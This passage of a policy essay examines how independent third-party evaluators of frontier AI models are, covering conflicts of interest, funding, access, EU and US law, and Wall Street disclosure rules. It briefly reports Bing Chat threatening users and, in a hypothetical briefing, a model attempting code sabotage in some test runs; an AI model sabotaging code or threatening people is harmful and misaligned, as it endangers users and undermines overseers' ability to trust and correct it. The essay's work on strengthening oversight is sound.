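These conditions are stricter than AEF-1, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly meets them. Anthropic signs off on reports by new evaluators, so those evaluators don't have full editorial control. Accenture, whose AI business was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also seems to fail the condition on other dealings with the developer, because it and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. OpenAI gives its assessors the access it thinks each evaluation needs, which is less than a senior employee would have.

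The exception for intellectual property could undo much of the third condition. In its November study, METR reported that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could fairly call nearly all such information intellectual property. Anthropic might therefore have been able to remove most of METR's best evidence and still comply with the condition as written. The word "critical" would narrow the exception only if someone other than the company decided what was critical.

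The letter also doesn't stop a company from watching the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. A company that can read every prompt learns what the evaluator suspects, and can prepare its response to the findings before the evaluator has finished.

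### Job offers, relatives and rivals

Bak-Coleman tests AEF-1 with an invented example. Andy founds an AI company with his sister Ann, and they ask their father to invest. Andy then gives Ann his shares and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report, partly because he wants the company to keep inviting him, and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The example is deliberately silly, but parts of it resemble real cases.

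Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Readers would want to know about these ties, even though there is no evidence that either of them slanted a report, and someone who has left OpenAI may well be harder on it than a stranger. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well as current ones, and *PNAS*, for example, covers the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could close this gap by adding one line about past interests.

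Job offers are a more serious problem because the reward is still to come. One member of METR's team for the November study was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question on simultaneous employment, which was literally correct, but it disclosed the talks in the study's disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1's general clause on conflicts therefore covered what the specific question missed, but it did not require METR to take the person off the study.

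METR has a stricter test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes with approval in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider reading this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Discussing a job with the company under review would probably fail that test unless the person had a minor role. The weakness is that METR applies the test to itself, and its staff can easily imagine that a reasonable outsider would trust their colleagues.

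The general clause also seems to cover family ties, since a sister's shares in the company are plainly a potential conflict. A specific question, such as "Does a close relative own shares in the developer?", would still be better, because an evaluator can decide in good faith that a relationship isn't relevant but can't answer that question wrongly by accident. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Such relationships are common in a small field where evaluators and developers share friends and offices.

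AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but the clause doesn't mention the developer's competitors, so in principle Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and there is no sign that the stake gives Anthropic any control. The usual concern is that an assessor will favor the developer, but a rival's investment could bias it against the developer. It could also give OpenAI a reason to show Goodfire less.

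Future access is the hardest conflict to write a rule for. Readers would learn nothing from an evaluator's declaration that it hopes for another invitation, because nearly every evaluator would have to make the same one. The Forum's letter is more useful because it opposes retaliation. It mentions lawsuits and lost funding, and its general wording would also cover a company that ended an evaluator's access as punishment. But a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, and it would be hard to prove that the evaluator's last report was the cause.

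Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journals have a conflict policy of about one page, and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI. The length comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access, time and methods. The complaint about references is stronger, because medicine has decades of experience with industry money and AEF-1 could have borrowed more from it.

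### Who funds the evaluators?

METR now refuses donations even from employees of frontier companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

METR still uses a significant amount of free model access from developers, for engineering as well as evaluations. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, but company credits as only partly under its control because the company can withdraw them. By that measure, METR is somewhat less independent than its refusal of cash suggests. The more engineering it does with free models, the more a withdrawal would disrupt its work.

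Bak-Coleman's larger objection is to the donors. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund organisations that evaluate the companies. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, has worked for OpenAI, a university research centre and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had the same kind of funding.

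The objection has some basis. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR doesn't indicate which of its donors own shares in AI companies. AEF-1's clause on control wouldn't cover a donor who owns shares, because the donor is not the developer, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard lets these stakes go undisclosed. Such a donor can create a problem without asking for anything, because METR's staff can look up who invested in Anthropic.

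Much of the money comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. Many of its donors think an AI catastrophe is among the most urgent problems in the world. Bak-Coleman considers such fears the work of cranks, and doubts that the public will accept evaluators from one small movement as legitimate overseers. The problem is partly political, because a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could attack its donors, much as OpenAI complained to NBC about who funded a critical reporter.

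The two criticisms seem to predict opposite biases, because donors with shares would presumably want reassuring reports and donors who fear catastrophe would want alarming ones. But both groups might welcome a finding that AI is extremely powerful, since it would raise the value of the shares and support the fears of catastrophe. Both might also take less interest in ordinary harms, such as errors in medical advice. The choice of questions evaluators study is therefore a concern, as well as whether they answer them honestly.

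METR's reply, in effect, is that its money comes from many sources. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. This makes it harder for any one donor to punish METR, but it does less to address concerns about ideology if many of the larger donors share the same outlook. METR's page naming its supporters does not show how much each gives, and some of this information may have to stay private. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its policy sorts information about funding and relationships with laboratories into six levels, from public to internally restricted.

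### Would stricter rules leave enough experts?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone with past ties to developers would leave too few experts. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them learned at a frontier company. An evaluator without any of them would probably miss problems that a former employee would spot quickly.

The argument works against a total ban, but not against narrower rules. Suppose an evaluator has 20 qualified researchers, eight of whom worked for a developer in the past four years, including three for Anthropic. Banning all eight leaves 12 people, while barring people only from assessments of their own former employer leaves 17 for a study of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites an even milder rule that American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion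 but not vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, a former Anthropic engineer could explain to METR how the company trains models and let colleagues judge its risks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues offer stronger safeguards than AEF-1 does. These include cooling-off periods, public registers of conflicts, and letting an assessor report "insufficient evidence" as a finding.

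A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and the body that assesses it. It would do the most good for moves from evaluator to developer, which AEF-1 doesn't cover. If METR's staff couldn't join Anthropic for a year after assessing it, Anthropic would have less to offer them during the assessment. But the wait would make it harder for evaluators to recruit, because the people they need could earn far more elsewhere and would have to give up that option for a year. A short wait that applies only to the company a person has assessed seems a reasonable compromise.

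A register would put ties in one place instead of leaving them scattered across the footnotes of separate reports. Bak-Coleman had to assemble his own diagram of the connections from public sources. With a register, a journalist could quickly look up a METR researcher's past employers, and an evaluator would find it harder to leave out an awkward one.

"Insufficient evidence" may be the most valuable of the three, because an evaluator whose only options are "safe" and "unsafe" will feel pressure to pick one. Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion if a company doesn't provide enough evidence, and investors treat that as a bad sign. METR reached conclusions in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol even though its measurements had become unreliable. A standard verdict of "insufficient evidence" would have made it clearer to readers how little the tests had shown, and given OpenAI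 a reason to allow more time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Levels like these would make it harder for a company to describe both a ten-day test and a year-long audit only as "independent".

### What the law requires

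The EU comes closest to requiring independent evaluation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and anything the developer's own employees can use. Experts with a legal right of access don't need the developer's goodwill, so these powers could end access dependence for the evaluators the Commission appoints, which no voluntary standard can do.

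Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to choose qualified, independent external evaluators for models with serious risks. They can go without if the model is similar to one that is already acceptably safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against outsiders who responsibly test a released model and publish what they find. That promise is more specific than anything in the Forum's letter, although signing the code is voluntary.

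The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what "independent" means. The definition matters because a loose one could let a developer satisfy the code by hiring a consulting firm that wants its business.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. The Act protects certain employees who report dangers, but probably not embedded evaluators, who work for someone else. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but not until 2028.

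No federal statute requires outside evaluation, and both the White House accord and the federal testing scheme are voluntary. Because the scheme's framework is still unpublished, outsiders don't know whether private evaluators can take part, whether a developer may review the results, or whether anyone will publish them. Outsiders also don't know what the agencies accept from a developer in place of their own tests.

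Government testers at least work under ordinary federal ethics law. A federal employee who is negotiating for a job with a company generally may not work on a matter that affects its finances, and breaking this rule is a crime. So an official at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who was in job talks with Anthropic would ordinarily have had to stop working on its models, whereas a METR researcher in the same position only had to disclose the talks. Officials must also normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year.

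### The missing rule on private guidance

Most current independence rules concern who the evaluator is, what it can see and what it may publish. They deal much less with private guidance from the developer.

| Instrument | Closest requirement | How far it covers private guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control over methods, and transparency about them | Could reveal a developer's setup guide, but probably not its advice on wording |
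| Forum's letter | Disclosure of methods, access and terms | Much the same, and it encourages private talks with staff without requiring a record |
| Conflict registers | Disclosure of jobs, money and relationships | Not at all |
| EU code of practice | Independent external evaluators | Only if the definition of "independent" comes to include it |
| California's Act | A report on how far outside evaluators were involved | Not specifically |
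| US federal scheme | Unpublished | Unknown |

An evaluator with full editorial control and no shares in the developer or past ties to it could satisfy nearly every rule in the table and still use the developer's preferred settings, benchmarks and explanation of a bad result. Even if the developer's suggestions were good, readers could not tell which of the evaluator's judgments came from them. METR already publishes much of what companies tell it, including OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so disclosure is possible.

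The gap is wider for other assessors. AEF-1 and the Forum's letter are for evaluators, so they don't cover a reporter on an embargoed call, a blogger with early access or a forecaster with friends at Anthropic. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which publish the kind of scores that appear in launch-day headlines, signed the letter. But its conditions apply to evaluators embedded in a company, so they don't cover a benchmark firm that gets a model a week early.

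## Which Wall Street rules would work for AI evaluation?

The most useful Wall Street rule to borrow is probably the one that made banks pay for research by firms they hadn't chosen. A log of private contacts would also help and would take little effort. A direct copy of Regulation Fair Disclosure would achieve almost nothing, because the rule exempts disclosures to anyone who agrees to keep them confidential, and evaluators who test unreleased models normally sign NDAs.

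Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, would call all of these "process" regulation, meaning rules about how companies go about their work. Requiring nutrition labels is a process rule, while banning an ingredient is a "substantive" one. They argue that governments shouldn't wait for strong evidence of harm before passing process rules, because companies' selective disclosure is one reason the evidence is weak. They don't discuss analysts or bankers, and the AI versions of the Wall Street rules are untested and mostly inferred from how the originals worked in finance.

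### Keeping the launch team away from the evaluators

The Global Settlement separated analysts from bankers at the same firm. METR has no bankers, so the rule would change nothing there. The conflict is inside the developer, where some employees want a launch to go well and others decide what evaluators may see and publish. At OpenAI these groups overlapped, since the communications team was among those that had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. A developer could leave redactions to security and legal staff whose managers aren't involved in launches and whose bonuses don't depend on them, since communications staff know much more about press coverage than about whether a sentence would help someone build a weapon.

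The original rule fits Accenture better, because Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic and its AI business also evaluates Anthropic. Accenture could put the two teams under separate managers and bar the partnership team from reading draft reports. But the evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to evaluate it again. Wall Street analysts had a similar problem, because they still wanted access to the companies they covered after they were separated from bankers.

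### Pay and a public record of verdicts

OpenAI already promises that payment never depends on an evaluator's findings. The settlement went further and made a significant part of an analyst's pay depend on the accuracy of the research. An evaluator could likewise tie its staff's pay to accuracy and never reward them for winning another contract. Developers could also commit to several years of payments that they can't cancel after a harsh report.

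Accuracy is much harder to measure in AI evaluation than in stock research. A share price shows within a year or so whether a "buy" rating was a good idea. But if an evaluator calls a model unsafe and the developer doesn't release it, nobody may ever learn whether the evaluator was right.

Track records build much more slowly for AI evaluators than for stock analysts. If a careful evaluator's verdicts prove correct 90% of the time and a lenient one's 80%, it takes about 70 checked verdicts to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. An analyst who forecasts quarterly earnings for 15 companies makes 60 forecasts a year and would reach 70 in about 14 months. An evaluator that assesses ten models a year would need seven years, or longer if some verdicts are never confirmed or refuted. The developer's share price wouldn't be a reliable check on the evaluator's verdicts, because investors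 may well welcome news that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

The settlement also made firms publish their analysts' ratings every quarter. An evaluator could similarly publish a table of every model it has assessed, with the dates, terms and verdict, and include any assessment whose publication the developer blocked. Readers could then see whether the evaluator had ever reached a conclusion that a developer disliked.

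A run of favourable verdicts would be weaker evidence of bias in AI evaluation than it was on Wall Street. Shares can't all do better than average, so 35 buy ratings for every sell looked absurd, but it is quite possible that 35 models in a row posed little danger. The table would be most useful where several evaluators had judged the same models, because an evaluator that was always the most lenient would stand out. Evaluators could start publishing such tables now if their contracts let them reveal which models they have tested.

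### Logs instead of chaperones

The banks complained that the settlement's chaperoning rules for analysts and bankers also burdened harmless contacts, such as a client's request for an introduction, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC agrees to ease long standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025). Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, called the requirements "outdated and costly".

A chaperone could do more damage in AI than on Wall Street by discouraging a developer's employees from admitting that something had gone wrong. A written log would be less intrusive. The evaluator would record each briefing, the job titles of those present, the documents it received, any advice on methods or wording, and any changes the company asked for. The log would cover private guidance, which AEF-1 and most other current standards largely miss.

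The log would need limits. If each of Apollo Research's six people inside OpenAI had ten work conversations a day for 80 working days, a complete log would have 4,800 entries, and nobody would read it. The log should cover guidance and requests, including spoken ones, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by telephoning. It should leave out conversations in which an employee privately reports a problem, because a developer that could read those entries could easily work out who had talked.

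### A fund for evaluators the developer didn't choose

The settlement firms had to pay for independent research, and an outside consultant had the final say over which reports their clients received. The AI counterpart would be a fund that all large developers pay into, run by a body that assigns evaluators to models. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators, pay them directly or decide whether to invite them back, all of which the September pledges left to them. The settlement firms committed $432.5 million to independent research over about five years, or $86.5 million a year. If a thorough assessment costs $2 million, which is a guess, that annual amount would pay for 43 assessments.

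The comparison fails on access because an independent stock researcher could work from a company's published accounts, but even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model without being given access to it. The fund would need a right of access, which would probably require a law. The EU's draft rules would give this kind of right to experts appointed by the European Commission.

The shortage of evaluators is another weakness. If only four organisations can run a certain biological test and two have ties to the developer, the fund has only two independent evaluators to choose from. Steady money would help new evaluators start, though training their staff would take years.

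Evaluators would also depend on the fund instead of the developer, so who runs the fund matters a great deal. A board of company executives would defeat the purpose. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that outside audits require trust in the auditors' independence and accuracy, "both notoriously difficult", and recommend exploring ways to oversee third-party audits.

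Under the settlement, firms printed the independent rating next to their own on clients' statements. A developer could likewise print an assigned evaluator's verdict beside its own claims in the launch announcement, where a reporter on deadline would see it.

### Why a copy of Regulation Fair Disclosure would fail

An AI version of the regulation would require a developer that gives one assessor important private information to give it to everyone. The most obvious problem is the exemption for confidentiality agreements. Under SEC staff guidance, a company can share secrets even with a stock analyst who agrees to keep them confidential, and it needn't also obtain a promise not to trade. A literal copy would exempt disclosures to almost every evaluator that tests a model before release, and to every reporter who agrees to an embargo.

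Removing the exemption would create a different problem, because a method for getting round a model's safeguards should stay secret for as long as it works. Publishing a company's quarterly earnings early does little harm, since they become public within weeks anyway.

The regulation also does nothing about a company that tells nobody. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong, but a rule against selective disclosure wouldn't have required one.

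The exemption that credit-rating agencies once had (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001) would be a better model. A similar rule for AI could let a developer share secrets with an evaluator that uses them only for its assessment and publishes a verdict. A promise to keep them secret would no longer be enough. But the agencies' record before the 2008 crisis shows that a published verdict can still be dishonest, so this rule would work best alongside the fund.

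### Where the real rule already applies

Regulation Fair Disclosure already applies to several AI developers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* says the rule covers companies that have registered a class of securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or that must file reports under section 15(d).

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Does the rule bind it? |
|---|---|---|
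| Alphabet (Google), Microsoft and Meta | Listed | Yes |
| SpaceX, which has an AI division | Listed since June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Unlisted, with a confidential filing at the SEC | Apparently not |

Anthropic's registration statement had not taken effect when the company announced it on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The company began trading on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A company has to register its shares before an American exchange can list them, so the rule should now apply to Anthropic.

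OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the news to leak. The draft alone doesn't bring the company under the rule. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

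Large private companies may also have to register once they have enough shareholders. But a 2012 law raised the threshold from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000, or 500 who aren't "accredited" (wealthy or expert) investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025) that employees paid in shares don't count, and that an investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people invest through it.

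Suppose Alphabet learns, two weeks before a planned launch, that its new model has failed a safety test and will be three months late. It may tell an evaluator or a newspaper reporter, because the rule doesn't cover disclosures to them. It may also tell a fund manager who agrees to keep the news confidential until the announcement. If it deliberately tells a fund manager who has made no such promise, and the news is important to investors, it must tell the public at the same time. A blogger who owns Alphabet shares would be a harder case, because the rule applies only if Alphabet could reasonably foresee that the blogger would trade on the news.

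A three-month delay to an important model could well affect the share price. A bad safety result that causes no delay might not, but developers can hardly argue that safety never matters to investors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic used those pages to describe its risks and warned that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity".

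Insider-trading law covers some of what Regulation Fair Disclosure leaves out. Someone who agrees to keep a company's information confidential generally may not trade on it, even without separately promising not to. This now matters to the METR staff who have Anthropic laptops, because they may know things that would move the share price. METR's own unpublished reports could move it too. Regulation Fair Disclosure wouldn't normally apply when METR shows a draft to outside reviewers, because METR doesn't speak for Anthropic. METR would therefore be wise to make those reviewers promise not to trade.

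An unlisted developer can also move other companies' share prices. Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's partnerships sent the shares of Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD soaring. In June 2026, a report that OpenAI might delay its own listing hurt the shares of SoftBank and the banks, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). While OpenAI stays outside the rule, it could tell a favoured investor about its next partner without having to tell the public, though the investor might still break the law by trading on the information.

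Strauss and colleagues propose wider disclosure duties that would apply even without a private leak. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. Strauss and colleagues want a similar item for serious AI failures, an annual section on AI risks, and a reversal of the 2012 changes that let large companies stay private. They examined 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI and found that almost all concerned business deals and results. Their proposal would help with incidents like Bing Chat's if investors cared about them, but they deliberately leave out "abstract capabilities", which evaluators often study.

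Securities law might also make public some evidence that evaluators can't publish. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), two of the same researchers complained that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power, and urged the SEC to ask for more disclosure. Better figures on Anthropic's computing would help readers judge METR's redacted study of the company.

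### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI gave everyone some of its most sensitive data at once. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the "pretraining loss" of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, OpenAI gave each model text it had not trained on and recorded the probability it gave to each next fragment. If the correct fragments had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

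−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Two days later METR published a calculation based on the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from about 2% to about 14%.

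Outsiders could then dispute METR's reading. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research results then arrived together in about March. On that view, OpenAI was catching up, and the new pace may not last.

Anyone can use the published numbers to check roughly whether a backlog explains the change. Nine months at the new pace lowers the loss by 0.117, while two years at the old pace lowers it by only 0.044, so a backlog alone doesn't seem to explain it. But the question is still open. If OpenAI was stuck for two of the earlier years, the old pace understates what it could normally have done. gw also thinks OpenAI trained much larger models this year.

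METR's redacted study of Anthropic earlier that month gave outsiders much less information. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew one of its graphs with different trend lines and found that a jump followed by a milder acceleration also fitted quite well. But the reader couldn't examine most of the evidence behind the graph, because METR "weren't allowed to share almost any of the relevant data".

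OpenAI's disclosure also put pressure on Anthropic. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and said he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This looks a little like unravelling, in which one company's disclosure makes another's silence look worse. Anthropic had been publicly listed for two weeks by then, so it might well have broken Regulation Fair Disclosure if it had first shown the curve to a friendly hedge fund without a confidentiality agreement.

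A company that tells everyone at once can still choose what to disclose. OpenAI picked the measure, the date and the test text. The text came from its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors, who had shown less interest than it hoped and would welcome news of faster progress. There is no evidence that it published for this reason. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. A model could become much more capable, or more dangerous, while its loss stayed the same.

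### One briefing under a possible rule

The rule could require a log of each briefing and publication on release day. Suppose a developer, Alder, briefs an evaluator, Birch, three weeks before a launch. Birch logs the meeting and everything Alder says or hands over. When Alder releases the model, it must publish what it shared with Birch, except for anything on a short list of sensitive subjects agreed beforehand.

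| What Alder told Birch | What the public gets on release day |
|---|---|
| A setup guide that recommends eight hours for each hacking task | The whole guide |
| The results of 14 safety tests | Twelve results, the names of two biological tests whose results are secret, and the fact that Alder ran 20 tests |
| A confidential training method | A statement that Alder described a confidential method |
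| A claim that a software bug caused most of the model's attempts to sabotage code | The claim and the original result, 48 attempts in 400 runs |
| A suggestion to call the risk of sabotage "low" instead of "moderate" | The suggestion, word for word |

Birch's report has two main conclusions. The first is that the model completed 55% of the hacking tasks with Alder's settings and 20% with Birch's own, which other people can check once the model is public. The second is that the risk of sabotage is low, but Birch concludes this only because it accepts Alder's explanation of the bug, which depends on confidential training records. Birch marks this conclusion "depends on evidence readers cannot see".

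A second evaluator, Cedar, then checks the marked conclusion. The fund chooses Cedar, so Alder can't pick a friendly evaluator. Cedar studies the records before reading Birch's reasoning, because otherwise it might repeat Birch's mistake. It finds that the bug was real, fixes it and runs the test again. The model still attempts sabotage in 20 of 400 runs.

Cedar publishes both figures and says the bug explained only a little over half of the attempts. Readers now have good reason to doubt the word "low", and Alder's training method is still secret. Cedar can also say whether the items Alder withheld belonged on the sensitive list.

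The check might take a month, and Alder would probably not delay the launch for it. Until Cedar finished, readers could at least see from the mark which conclusion to treat with caution. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, it would make sense to finish the check before release.

### What the rule might cost

Alder might respond by telling Birch less. When Regulation Fair Disclosure ended many private briefings, large companies mostly replaced them with public announcements, but small ones mostly didn't. A listed company has to report its earnings eventually, so it gains little by keeping them from everyone, but no American law requires a developer to explain a strange test result to an evaluator. If Alder expected its explanation to be published, it might not mention the bug at all, and Birch wouldn't know what caused the 48 acts of sabotage.

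Alder could also write vaguer briefing notes, have lawyers review them first, or claim that nearly everything is sensitive. Each extra evaluator with access to the training records raises the risk of a leak. Small developers would find the paperwork harder than OpenAI would, and Guha and colleagues warn that some AI rules could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

A minimum standard of access would prevent some of this. For example, Alder would have to give evaluators a list of every safety test it had run, whether or not it wanted to hold a briefing. Someone would also need the power to punish Alder for a false list. In finance, selective disclosure seems to have returned once the SEC lost a court case and stopped enforcing the rule against it, and no American agency has a comparable job in AI.

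Until there is one, the rule would have to be voluntary, and a sensible start would be facts that developers would be embarrassed to withhold. A competitor would learn very little from the setup guide, the number of tests or the list of requested changes. In their next contracts, evaluators could ask for permission to publish all three.
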